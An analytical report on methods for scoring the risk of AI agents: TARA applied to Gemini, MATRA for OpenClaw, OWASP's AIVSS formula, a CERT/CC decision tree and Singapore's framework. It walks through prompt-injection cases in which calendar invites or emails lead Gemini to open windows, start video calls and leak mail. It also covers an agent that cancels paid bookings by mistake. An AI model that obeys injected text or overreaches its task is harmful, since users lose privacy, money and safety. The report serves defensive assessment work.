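A main model in Gemini plans each task and hands parts of it to specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and so on. The calendar agent had no authority over the windows, but it reported back to the main model, which could call on the home agent. Text in an invitation could therefore affect the house.

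On Android phones, Gemini could also open other apps, including Zoom, and video-call apps normally have permission to use the camera. An assessor who listed only Google's services would have missed this, so the list has to include every app the assistant can open and what each app has permission to do. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) likewise says that physical harm can extend to any physical action the hijacked application has authority to perform.

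Browser agents have similar access through the sites where their user is logged in. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a demonstration in which researchers at the browser company Brave got Perplexity's Comet browser to fetch one-time passwords from email and to open banking sites. The paper calls even a minimal failure rate unacceptable for agents with that kind of access.

### How the assessment works

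Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) comes from a security standard for cars, ISO/SAE 21434. Nassi and colleagues adapted it to people who use an assistant at home, in four steps:

1. Identify what the user has to lose and who might want to harm them. The assets are personal data, apps, devices, and the user's whereabouts and state of mind. The adversaries include burglars, marketers and suspicious spouses, none of them AI experts.
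2. List the threats and score each one for impact and likelihood.
3. Combine the two scores in a matrix.
4. Propose defences and score the threats again.

Impact has four categories. A threat with no effect in a category is "negligible" there, and the other levels are as follows:

| Category | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Under $100 | Under $1,000 | Under $10,000 | Over $10,000 |
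| Operational | Easy to reverse | Some effort to reverse | Significant effort to reverse | A lost capability, such as a stolen account |
| Safety | Slight distress | Significant distress, or a slight physical effect | A physical effect that could lead to something worse | Danger to life |
| Privacy | Non-sensitive data | The user's rough location | Important data, such as meetings | Sensitive data, such as emails or live video |

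A threat's impact is its highest level in any category, so a critical loss of privacy counts as critical even if nothing else happens.

Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. The scores cover equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and how much the user has to do. An average below 0.6 is "very unlikely", the next three levels end at 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, and an average of 2.4 or more is "very likely".

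The matrix then gives the risk:

| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

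### Disclosed emails and opened windows

Disclosing emails is critical for privacy and negligible in the other three categories, so its impact is critical. For likelihood, the attacker needs a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2) and the victim's email address (2). The attack can happen at any time (3) after less than a day's preparation (3), and the user only has to do something they do often (2). The average is

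(3 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

which is "very likely", and the matrix makes the risk critical. The experiment itself disclosed one subject line. The rating reflects what someone's email might contain, which is reasonable when judging consequences, but it shouldn't be read as evidence of a stolen mailbox.

Opening the windows has the same likelihood score. Its operational impact is minor because the user can close them again, and its financial impact is negligible. Its safety impact is severe because a burglar could climb in, and its privacy impact is critical because somebody could photograph the user at home. The risk gets the top rating because of its privacy impact. Based on safety alone, it would be rated "very high", one level lower.

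The financial rating seems inconsistent with the safety rating. Nassi and colleagues count a burglar climbing in as a safety risk but not a financial one, though the burglar might well take $5,000 worth of jewellery, which would be a severe loss. This doesn't change the final score here, but an assessor should trace a harm's consequences equally far in every category. The ratings also depend on the home, since both the burglar and the photographer are much less of a worry in a tenth-floor flat.

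Somebody in the room can close a window in seconds. If the user is away, the open window may go unnoticed for hours or days, and closing it after a burglary does not recover what was stolen.

### Ten of fourteen

| Outcome | Impact | Original risk | Risk with proposed defences | The same, if attacks were slightly easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live video, opened windows, disclosed emails, worm | Critical | Critical | Medium | High |
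| Phishing | Critical | Very high | Medium | High |
| Disclosed meetings | Severe | Very high | Medium | High |
| Abusive content, boiler, lights, location | Moderate | High | Low | Medium |
| Spam, deleted event, downloaded file | Minor | Medium | Very low | Low |
| Disinformation | Negligible | Low | Very low | Very low |

(The last column is a recalculation, explained below.)

The paper's main result is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but only 10 of the 14 threats it lists are rated that high, which is 71%. The paper probably counted the video call twice, because its summary table has separate entries for starting the call by invitation and by email. That would make it 11 of 15, or 73%.

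Both percentages depend on which threats the authors listed and how they divided them. If they had treated the lights and the boiler as one threat, the share would be 9 of 13, or 69%. If they had added six more nuisances like spam, it would be 10 of 20, or 50%, with no change in the risk to anyone's home. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for agents, draws up such a list more systematically. It makes a table of the ways a risk can enter an agent and the harms that can result, and considers each combination. Somebody still has to choose the rows and columns, but a missing combination is easier to spot.

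The percentage is also a poor guide to how often people come to harm. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), the car standard calls its equivalent of the likelihood score "attack feasibility", which is a better name for what the Gemini study measured. None of the six factors covers how many people own internet-connected windows, how many burglars would break in this way, or how often the attack works when someone tries it.

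Nassi and colleagues use the 73% figure to answer companies that consider attacks on deployed AI systems a low risk. Their experiments refute one reason for that view, that such attacks require rare expertise and expensive computers. Another reason was that few such attacks had happened outside laboratories, and a feasibility score doesn't measure how often attacks happen.

### How much depends on judgement

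The study's ratings are expert judgement, and some look too high. Turning the lights on or off counts as a high risk because the scale rates any slight physical effect as "moderate". If the effects on the lights and boiler were rated minor instead, the number of risks rated high or worse would fall from ten of 14 to eight, or 57%. The likelihood scores affect this share less. Taking one point off every attack's likelihood total would leave the same ten risks rated high or worse.

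Other experts might well have reached similar ratings. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of an agent payment protocol, eight independent participants chose the same severity band as the original rater in 111 of 120 ratings. However, that analysis used a different scoring method, and agreement doesn't prove that a rating is right.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues that matrices like this one can introduce errors at every stage of an assessment, and recommends using quantities instead. The Gemini scale has at least two such problems. One is that averaging lets easy factors make up for a nearly impossible one. An attack that required the assistant's internal code would score 0 for knowledge. With the other scores unchanged, its average would be 13 ÷ 6, or about 2.2, which still counts as "likely".

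The other problem is that the scale measures harm to only one user. A worm that spreads from mailbox to mailbox gets the same critical rating as a single disclosure of emails, although the worm's downstream effects could be thousands of times larger.

### Scoring the threats again

In the fourth step, Nassi and colleagues propose a combination of five defences:

- keeping each agent's context separate
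- screening inputs and outputs with fixed rules
- asking the user before an action that involves outside data
- comparing what the assistant would do with and without that data
- limiting how many agents or tools one request can start

They judge that an attacker would then need a cluster of specialised processors (1), doctoral-level skill in AI (1), inside knowledge of the defences (0) and months of preparation (0). The scores for opportunity (3) and user interaction (2) stay the same. The average falls to 7 ÷ 6, or about 1.17, which is rated "unlikely", and no outcome is still rated above medium.

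These lower ratings assume the mitigations the paper proposes, and are based on reasoning about what an attacker would need rather than on repeating the attacks. They do not describe Gemini after Google's fixes, although the abstract's phrase "deployed mitigations" could suggest that they do.

The result is also very close to a boundary, since an average of 1.2 would count as "moderately likely". If preparation took weeks instead of months, the score would be 8 ÷ 6, or about 1.33, and six outcomes would be high risks again, as the last column of the table shows. An assessor should report the average along with the label.

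The scores improve only because likelihood falls. The impact of opening the windows stays critical, since the assistant can still open them. The paper recommends two measures that could reduce the damage, adding a button to reverse the assistant's actions and disconnecting agents the user doesn't need, but the new scores include neither. It leaves out disconnection on the grounds that most users aren't security experts and that a good defence should make a feature safe to use rather than remove it.

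That is a fair aim for Google, but a household can simply leave the windows unconnected. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) did something similar in its tests, giving its agent dummy devices and a few real ones, such as a smart light, but nothing critical.

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* explains that, under the standard, a carmaker that accepts a risk based on an assumption records its reasoning as a "cybersecurity claim", which it can then monitor. The Gemini reassessment contains such a claim, namely that an expert would need months to get past the defences. Writing it down lets everyone see what evidence would overturn the lower rating.

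### What Google changed

The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published in June, lists five layers of protection. Classifiers scan emails and files for malicious instructions, and added reminders tell the model to stick to the user's task. Gemini also removes suspicious links, asks the user to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event, and notifies the user when it has blocked an attack.

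In the response that Nassi and colleagues printed with their paper, Google says it extended confirmations to sensitive operations that involve Workspace data, several apps or the control of devices. It also says the defences held when it reran the original attacks with many variations, but it gives no success rates. Google calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

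Asking the user to confirm an action works better for home controls than for the joinery workshop's payments, because an attentive user who is asked whether to open the windows knows whether they want them open.

In August 2025, SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, reported another attack to Google, this one through messaging notifications. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, it could again control home devices and start Zoom calls, and could also plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory. Google fixed it in mid-November. In January 2026, SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reported that the security firm Miggo had used a calendar invitation to expose a user's private meetings, a flaw Google also fixed.

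These attacks suggest that a lower likelihood rating can go out of date within months. Gemini could still access the home devices and the calendar, so a new way of attacking it led to the same harms. The attacks don't directly test the lower ratings, though, because Google's defences were not the five that the researchers scored.

Google now describes prompt injection as a continuing problem, not something "you 'solve' and move on" (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). The company now simulates attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with and without each new defence. This is a firmer basis for a second score than asking experts what an attacker would need. However, the post doesn't publish the results, and the simulated attacks are variants of ones Google already knows about.

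### The same kind of assessment for OpenClaw

In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) similarly assessed OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In their scenario, a developer who runs a small booking website lets the agent answer customers' emails and use the live database. They rate impact and likelihood from low (1) to high (3) and multiply them, so the highest possible risk score is 9. The impact rating depends partly on recovery, ranging from low for harm that is quick to put right to high for harm that may be impossible to recover from.

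In the most detailed example, a malicious customer emails the agent to steal other customers' records. The attacker must take control of the agent and then get the data out. The assessor rates each step by its easiest route and uses the lower rating for the whole attack. This avoids the averaging problem in the Gemini study, because an easy first step can't make up for a nearly impossible second one.

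The risk is 9 by default. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access does not lower it, because the agent can still send data out by email or in its chat messages. Counting defences would therefore overstate the protection the sandbox gives on its own. Adding a list of approved email recipients and a filter on the agent's replies reduces the risk to 3.

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their likelihood ratings also rest on expert judgement, and suggest using data from tests and logs. Some such data exists for OpenClaw. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites an audit with 34 test cases in which the agent's overall pass rate was 58.9%. This figure is measured, but like the 73% it depends on the choice of cases.

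MATRA also covers accidents, which the Gemini study does not. In one scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the agent leaves out the condition "unpaid" and cancels the paid ones too. Customers receive cancellation notices, and the payment system starts trying to issue refunds. The risk score is 6, from a moderate likelihood and a high impact. The paper's impact table rates accidental damage to the database as only moderate, which would make the score 4, but its method gives each scenario the highest rating from any cause, including deliberate attack.

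Giving the agent read-only access to the database reduces the score from 6 to 3. The developer then has to cancel the unpaid bookings by hand.

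## Scoring severity with a formula: OWASP AIVSS

The Gemini and OpenClaw assessments combined ratings for impact and likelihood. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) instead takes the severity score that security teams already give a software flaw and raises it according to the kind of agent that has the flaw. The result is one number from 0 to 10.

AIVSS is still a draft. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) had reported that version 1.0 would come out in 2026, but 0.8 was still current in July, when Westcott reviewed it for the security company Spektion in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (2026).

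### The score it starts from

The formula needs a score from version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the US non-profit FIRST maintains. Microsoft and NVD scored EchoLeak with version 3.1, and OWASP tells assessors not to use 3.1 scores in its formula because the two versions measure different things.

To get a base score, an assessor answers eleven questions about the flaw, and a calculator turns the answers into a number. Five questions cover how hard the flaw is to exploit. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists these as where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, whether it depends on particular conditions, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to do something. The other six cover harm to confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (someone alters data) and availability (a service stops). The assessor rates each kind of harm as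 high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system and once for "subsequent systems", meaning any others harmed as a result.

At the joinery workshop, the vulnerable system is the accounts agent with its supplier record, and the bank account is a subsequent system. A forged invoice damages the integrity of both. CVSS 3.1 had only a yes-or-no question about scope, which Microsoft and NVD answered differently for EchoLeak. Under version 4.0, they would rate the harm to Copilot and to the mailboxes separately, though they could still disagree about where Copilot ends. For agents, OWASP advises counting every system a hijacked agent could reach through its tools or other agents.

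A base score describes the worst case without regard to any particular organisation. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* recommends adjusting it for current attacks and the organisation's own systems. Assessors can also fill in "supplemental" measures, which provide information but never change the score. Recovery is one of these measures in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*.

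### Ten factors

To argue for raising the score, OWASP gives the example of a database flaw rated 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a tool that only produces reports, but much worse in an agent that can read the database, work out what is valuable and email it to a competitor. OWASP calls such abilities force multipliers and scores ten of them, each as 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column has the scores for the workshop's accounts agent.

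| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Accounts agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is always in the loop | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Takes structured input only | Natural language drives its actions | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same action | Varies widely, with weak guardrails | 0.5 |
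| Opacity | Fully traceable | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on different roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Cannot change itself | Alters its tools or control flow, or writes and runs code | 0 |

The accounts agent gets 1 for autonomy because it pays without approval, and 1 for language because the text of an email can determine whom it pays. It gets 0.5 for tools because it can make changes, but only with a mailbox, a supplier record and a bank token. A strict assessor might well give it 1 for tools, since the bank token lets it move money. The total is 5.0.

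Some of these factors overlap with CVSS. An agent with powerful tools can harm more subsequent systems, which should already raise its CVSS base score, and the tools factor then raises the result again.

### The accounts agent's score

Suppose the flaw that lets an emailed invoice change a supplier's bank details has a CVSS score of 6.0. The formula first measures the gap between that score and 10, then adds a share of the gap. OWASP calls the added amount the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

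AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has published a working attack or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default. Its reasoning is that prompt injections are plain language, which anyone can copy, and that attackers can use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. With that default, the uplift is

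(10 − 6.0) × (5.0 ÷ 10) × 0.97 = 1.94

which brings the score to 7.94, or 7.9 after rounding. The bands are the ones CVSS uses: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. So the flaw has gone from Medium to High because of the agent it is in.

The last step is to multiply by the mitigation factor:

| Mitigation | Factor | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or weak | 1.00 | 7.9 | High |
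| Partial | 0.83 | 6.6 | Medium |
| Strong | 0.67 | 5.3 | Medium |

"Strong" means that the defences work, have been validated, and can be enforced consistently in real use. OWASP's default is 1.00 unless the assessor can demonstrate something better.

Before mitigation is taken into account, the severity band hardly depends on the assessor's finer judgements. For the same agent, any CVSS score from 4.1 to 7.9 gives a rating of High. With a CVSS score of 6.0, any factor sum from 2.5 to 7.5 also gives High, so two assessors could disagree about several factors and still report the same band.

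The drawback is that real improvements may not change the severity rating either. If the workshop made its bookkeeper approve every payment, the autonomy score would drop to 0 and the result to 7.6. If it also wiped the agent's memory after every session, the persistence score would drop to 0.5 and the result to 7.4, which is still High. The assessor could also enter the bookkeeper's approval as a mitigation, but that would count the same safeguard twice.

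The uplift also does not change how an agent's flaws rank if the ten factors and the threat multiplier are the same for each flaw. It moves every score the same fraction of the way towards 10, so the flaw with the highest CVSS score stays first. The ranking can change when an assessor compares flaws in different agents, or scores the factors differently for each flaw, as OWASP does in its examples.

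### Ten examples, all High or Critical

OWASP scored an attack scenario for each of its ten main risks, assuming no effective mitigation. These are five of them:

| Scenario | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| A deepfake extorts a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| False data makes an agent shut off a city's water | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
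| An insider poisons a public relations agent's knowledge base | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| An attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal, so it gives inaccurate results | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

Under AIVSS, seven of the ten scenarios are Critical and three are High. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0. OWASP chose these scenarios to illustrate serious risks, so high scores are expected. But if most of the flaws in a company's 40 agents were also rated High or Critical, the ratings would not help it much in deciding which to fix first.

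The assistant with the shifted goal has no tools that matter to the attack, and OWASP gives it 0 for tools. It still falls in the same severity band as the accounts agent, which can pay a fraudster $10,000 at a time. The assistant's score comes mostly from its memory, variability and use of natural language, which each count as much as tools because all ten factors have the same weight. All else being equal, an agent that scores 1 for autonomy and 1 for tools gets the same uplift as one that scores 1 for language and 1 for persistence.

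The severity band in that example also depends on a debatable half point. OWASP gives the assistant 1 for self-modification because it updates its own goal during the conversation. But on OWASP's scale, a 1 is for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, while agents that can change only their own prompts or configuration get 0.5. With 0.5, the factor sum would be 6.0 and the score 6.7, which is Medium.

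The water example shows how much the score depends on the underlying CVSS answers. OWASP rates the damage to the vulnerable system's integrity and availability as high and the damage to all subsequent systems as none, presumably because it treats the whole plant as one system. That boundary is defensible, but it leaves out hospitals and everyone else who needs the water. As a result, the downstream effects that make this the most frightening of the ten scenarios don't affect its score.

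When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, as it is for the assistant (5.0 against 2.1), OWASP concludes that the main problem is how the organisation has set up the agent. It advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before working on the technical flaw. This advice is useful even to an assessor who doesn't trust the sum of the two components, because it depends only on comparing them.

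### A final payment and a recallable one

None of the ten factors covers reversibility. Suppose the workshop's bank holds every payment to a new account for 48 hours, during which the workshop can cancel it. A second workshop has an identical agent, but its payments are final within seconds. Both agents get 7.9 because their CVSS answers and ten factor scores are the same. Yet the first workshop could lose nothing if its bookkeeper checks new payments every day, while the second would probably lose the money.

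An assessor could give the first workshop credit for the hold through the mitigation factor, since OWASP allows for mitigations that reduce impact. If the hold counted as partial mitigation, the score would be 6.6. A workshop with a mediocre filter for suspicious emails and no way to get its money back would also score 6.6. The formula uses one number for both kinds of mitigation, although the filter makes a loss less likely and the hold makes it smaller.

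AIVSS has no factor for irreversibility, although OWASP's contributors were aware that it matters. In a December 2025 survey, they ranked unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals among the three most severe risks. OWASP explains those rankings partly by the "irreversible real-world effects" that can follow when agents work with production infrastructure, financial systems or safety controls.

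Adding reversibility as an eleventh, equally weighted factor would not help much. The workshop whose payments are final would score 8.1 and the one with the hold 7.8. Both would still be High, and OWASP tells users to ignore differences within a band.

The recovery measure in CVSS doesn't fill the gap either. It records whether a system recovers by itself, needs someone to restore it, or can't be restored. The measure is supplemental, so it doesn't change the base score, and AIVSS uses only the base score. It is also about getting a service running again, which suits a crashed server better than a leaked price list. Still, an assessor can write "irrecoverable" next to a 7.9 to give the reader information that isn't in the score.

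The formula also captures the size of a loss only coarsely. If the workshop cut its payment limit from $10,000 to $100, the agent would have the same tools and probably the same 0.5 for them. The assessor might lower the CVSS integrity rating from high to low, but CVSS has no finer scale, and the formula doesn't require anyone to record an amount.

### Below the floor

OWASP describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor", and the agent's abilities add to it. The CVSS score is a floor before mitigation, but the mitigation factor multiplies the whole sum, including the CVSS part, so the final score can be lower. With strong mitigation, the accounts agent scores 5.3, below its CVSS score of 6.0.

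A result below 6.0 can be reasonable, because a base score assumes the worst case and good defences can make the real situation better. But within each mitigation level, the formula applies the same discount to every flaw and defence. Strong mitigation reduces a 10 to 6.7, so no agent with strong mitigation can score above Medium. The agent that infects internal systems drops from 9.9 to 6.6, and the one that can shut off a city's water drops from 9.2 to 6.1. With partial mitigation the maximum is 8.3, so no agent can be rated Critical.

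The answer about mitigation can thus outweigh all the others, and it is the one a team eager to release its agent has the most incentive to overstate. OWASP suggests that a committee use the scores, along with its own judgement, to decide how much review an agent needs before release. If a team wrongly rates its mitigation "strong", the agent could therefore get less of the testing that would have revealed the error. OWASP's demanding default helps prevent this, provided somebody outside the development team decides what counts as validated.

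MATRA handles defences better than AIVSS because its assessors retrace the attack after adding each defence. Under AIVSS, an assessor could give OpenClaw's sandbox 0.83 merely for existing, even though the sandbox alone did nothing to protect the customer data.

OWASP says 0.67 reflects a judgement that no defence can remove all the risk from systems that behave unpredictably. It calls the value a "provisional anchor" that the project's members agreed on, and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their mitigations work. That is reasonable for a draft, but until the data exists, a drop from 7.9 to 5.3 is not evidence that a defence has removed a third of the risk.

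### Arithmetic on labels

The objection to risk matrices with ordinal scales also applies to AIVSS. An ordinal scale ranks things but doesn't measure how far apart they are. Full autonomy is more than partial autonomy, but nobody has shown that it is twice as much, or that half a point of autonomy equals half a point of opacity. Adding the ten factors is valid only if both are true. The formula then subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the difference, as if each step on the CVSS scale were the same size.

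OWASP concedes part of this. It warns that its scores are "not interval data", that nobody should average them, and that 9.4 and 9.7 mean the same thing in practice. It says the decimals come from the calculation and don't imply a precise measurement of risk. Users should go by the severity band instead.

Reading only the severity band prevents false precision, but the band still depends on the questionable arithmetic. OWASP says the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 is meaningful because it crosses a band boundary. By the same rule, the insider's poisoned knowledge base (8.9) and the assistant with the shifted goal (7.1) are equivalent, even though the gap between them is more than four times as large. The boundaries come from CVSS, whose scores include no uplift for agents.

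*AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a planning tool based on AIVSS, uses sorting instead of arithmetic. It pairs each flaw with the AIVSS risks it could affect. Pairs with a risk that an assessor has confirmed come first, followed by those where the assessment was inconclusive, then those nobody has assessed. Within each group, it sorts by CVSS severity. Sorting suits ordinal scales, but it places a confirmed risk with a low-severity flaw ahead of an unassessed risk with a critical flaw. As a result, a company that has assessed few risks may get a more reassuring list than one that has assessed many.

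### Who can calculate it

Westcott doubts that most organisations can use AIVSS, because it requires detailed knowledge of the agent's design, expertise in AI security and a model of the possible attacks. The developers of an AI product may have all three, but the company that deploys the agent decides its tools and permissions, which determine much of the factor sum. The workshop's owner, for example, knows what the bank token allows but not how much the model's behaviour varies.

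Scores also go out of date. OWASP calls for a new assessment whenever the agent, its tools or the threats change materially. Westcott counted 555 releases of OpenAI's Codex between January and mid-July 2026. If 3% of them changed the risk, a company would have had to rescore a single flaw about 17 times. Spektion sells a competing approach, monitoring software as it runs, so Westcott has a reason to emphasize the burden of rescoring. But the count comes from public release notes, and Westcott says the 3% is an assumption.

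AIVSS can be applied to a flaw with no published entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, so another of Westcott's criticisms, that it requires one, is overstated. OWASP's own ten scenarios have no such entries. OWASP worked out their CVSS scores from descriptions, and the workshop could do the same.

A more basic limitation is that CVSS scores flaws that an attacker can exploit, while agents also do harm by accident. The PocketOS deletion had no attacker, so an assessor can't answer the question of where the attacker has to be. The assessor could score a related flaw, such as an overly privileged token in a readable file. That score would measure the severity of someone stealing the token, but not of the agent's misguided attempt to fix a credential mismatch.

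### A decision tree instead of a formula

OWASP is also working on a method that doesn't use a formula. It is based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a table to turn the answers to a few questions into a decision about how soon to act. The draft, *AIVSS*, is hosted by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws. It is at an early stage, and its introduction is still a placeholder.

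The possible decisions are to defer the problem, fix it at the next scheduled maintenance, fix it sooner than that ("out-of-cycle"), or fix it immediately. They depend on three things:

- **Exploitation:** there is no known attack, a public method exists, or attackers are using it.
- **Agentic impact:** the agent is a copilot, which works under tight constraints and human oversight; a specialist, with considerable autonomy in one area; or a prime mover, with broad autonomy and the ability to direct other systems.
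- **Systemic impact:** the harm would be contained, with negligible effect on the business; significant, such as a moderate financial loss or damage to a major business function; or critical, threatening the organisation's survival, public safety or critical infrastructure.

Further tables determine the agentic level. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Execution Power* combines an agent's autonomy, tools, ability to modify itself and ability to plan. The accounts agent acts in live systems without a person, carries out several steps by itself and can't modify itself, which gives it the highest level, "high leverage". CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* then combines that with how much the agent adapts to its surroundings and how predictable it is. The accounts agent has a lasting memory but a fixed identity, so "connected" fits best, and its partial logs make it "uncertain". The result is a specialist.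 For specialists, the final table is:

| Exploitation | Contained | Significant | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known attack | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Public method | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
| Active attacks | Out-of-cycle | Immediate | Immediate |

Losing $12,000 to a forged invoice is a significant harm for a firm with a dozen employees. Before autumn 2026, an assessor could have noted that the attack method was public and decided on "out-of-cycle". After Sublime Security described criminals sending invoices with hidden instructions for email agents, the decision would be "immediate". In the AIVSS formula, the same news raises the threat multiplier from 0.97 to 1.00 and the score from 7.9 to 8.0.

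The tree has clear advantages over the formula. It doesn't require adding a score for autonomy to a score for opacity, and the workshop's owner can see which answer led to the decision and dispute that answer. Systemic impact in the tree also depends on who would bear the loss. A large manufacturer might find $12,000 negligible, so the harm would be contained and the decision would be "out-of-cycle". The formula could give the same agent 7.9 at both firms.

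Assessors can also take some account of recovery when they use the tree, though none of its levels mentions it. If the bank's 48-hour hold reliably reduced the workshop's loss to almost nothing, an assessor could call the harm contained. Assessors must choose whether to count the loss before or after recovery, and two who choose differently will reach different decisions for the same agent.

The tree loses detail. It doesn't help a company with 30 problems marked "immediate" choose among them. For a specialist agent with active attacks, the decision is the same whether the possible harm is a moderate loss or the end of the business. The tree also has no place to enter a mitigation. Requiring the bookkeeper's approval for every payment would lower the agent's execution power to "capable", but the agent would still be a specialist. The decision would stay "immediate" unless the assessor also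 judged the possible harm to be smaller.

CERT/CC's draft still contains the judgements that the formula expresses as constants, but puts them in the cells of its tables. An agent that can only read, but plans and acts without a person, is rated "high leverage", the same as one that administers production systems. EchoLeak is a reason to take read-only agents seriously, but the draft doesn't explain that choice or any of the others. A table does make such choices easy to find, and an organisation that disagrees with one can change that cell without affecting the rest.

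OWASP intends the two methods to be used together: the band indicates severity, and the tree turns it into a decision. At the workshop, the result would be "7.9, High, fix immediately". The owner would still have to add by hand the $10,000 limit on each payment and the number of hours the bank allows for a recall.

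## Government methods: Singapore, Canada and the Five Eyes agencies

Singapore, Canada and the Five Eyes cyber agencies all tell assessors to consider reversibility, which the AIVSS formula leaves out. (The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.) Their methods serve different purposes, so each uses reversibility differently.

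| | Singapore | Canada | Five Eyes agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A planned use of an agent | Automated decisions about people | The security of agents, especially in government and critical infrastructure |
| Status | Guidance | Mandatory for federal departments | Guidance |
| Result | A judgement on whether and how to deploy | A level from I to IV, with duties attached | A list of safeguards |
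| Role of reversibility | One of five impact factors | One of many scored considerations | A design priority and a way to classify actions |

### Singapore's factors

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is a Singapore government agency. It published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It divides risk into impact and likelihood and lists factors that affect each:

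| Affects | Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Domain | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
| Impact | Sensitive data | Public information only | Customers' personal data, especially with a lasting memory |
| Impact | External systems | Internal or sandboxed tools | Sending data to other companies' services |
| Impact | Scope of actions | Reading, with a few set tools | Writing, or operating a whole computer |
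| Impact | Reversibility | Scheduling meetings | Emailing outsiders |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | Listing action points from a meeting | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Likelihood | External systems | A knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | The open web |
| Likelihood | Outside provider | An agent built in-house | A vendor's agent with limited transparency |
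| Likelihood | System complexity | One agent, working in sequence | Several agents handing work to one another |

External systems appear twice, under impact because an agent that sends data out can leak it, and under likelihood because an agent that reads outside material is easier to hijack. The joinery workshop's mailbox exposes its accounts agent to both problems.

IMDA adds that a change may be hard to reverse once it triggers obligations, such as a contract or a sale. Suppose the workshop's agent accepts a merchant's quote for $4,000 of oak in the wrong thickness. This changes one field in the workshop's records from "quoted" to "ordered", and the bookkeeper can change it back in seconds. But the merchant may still insist on payment, even if nobody has cut or loaded any wood. An assessor therefore has to know what each action commits the principal to, as well as what it changes in a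 database. Whoever handles the firm's contracts probably understands those commitments better than its software developer does.

IMDA provides no scores and no rule for combining the factors. Each organisation judges whether the remaining risk is tolerable, so two assessors could agree on every factor and still disagree about whether to deploy, but they do not have to add a score for autonomy to a score for opacity. To make the judgement less vague, IMDA recommends threat modelling, which means working out the specific steps an attacker could take, and taint tracing, which means following untrusted data through every workflow it can reach. At the workshop, taint tracing would lead from the mailbox to the supplier record and then to the bank.

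### Does autonomy make harm likelier or worse?

IMDA counts autonomy as a likelihood factor because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable and so more likely to make mistakes. AIVSS counts autonomy toward severity instead.

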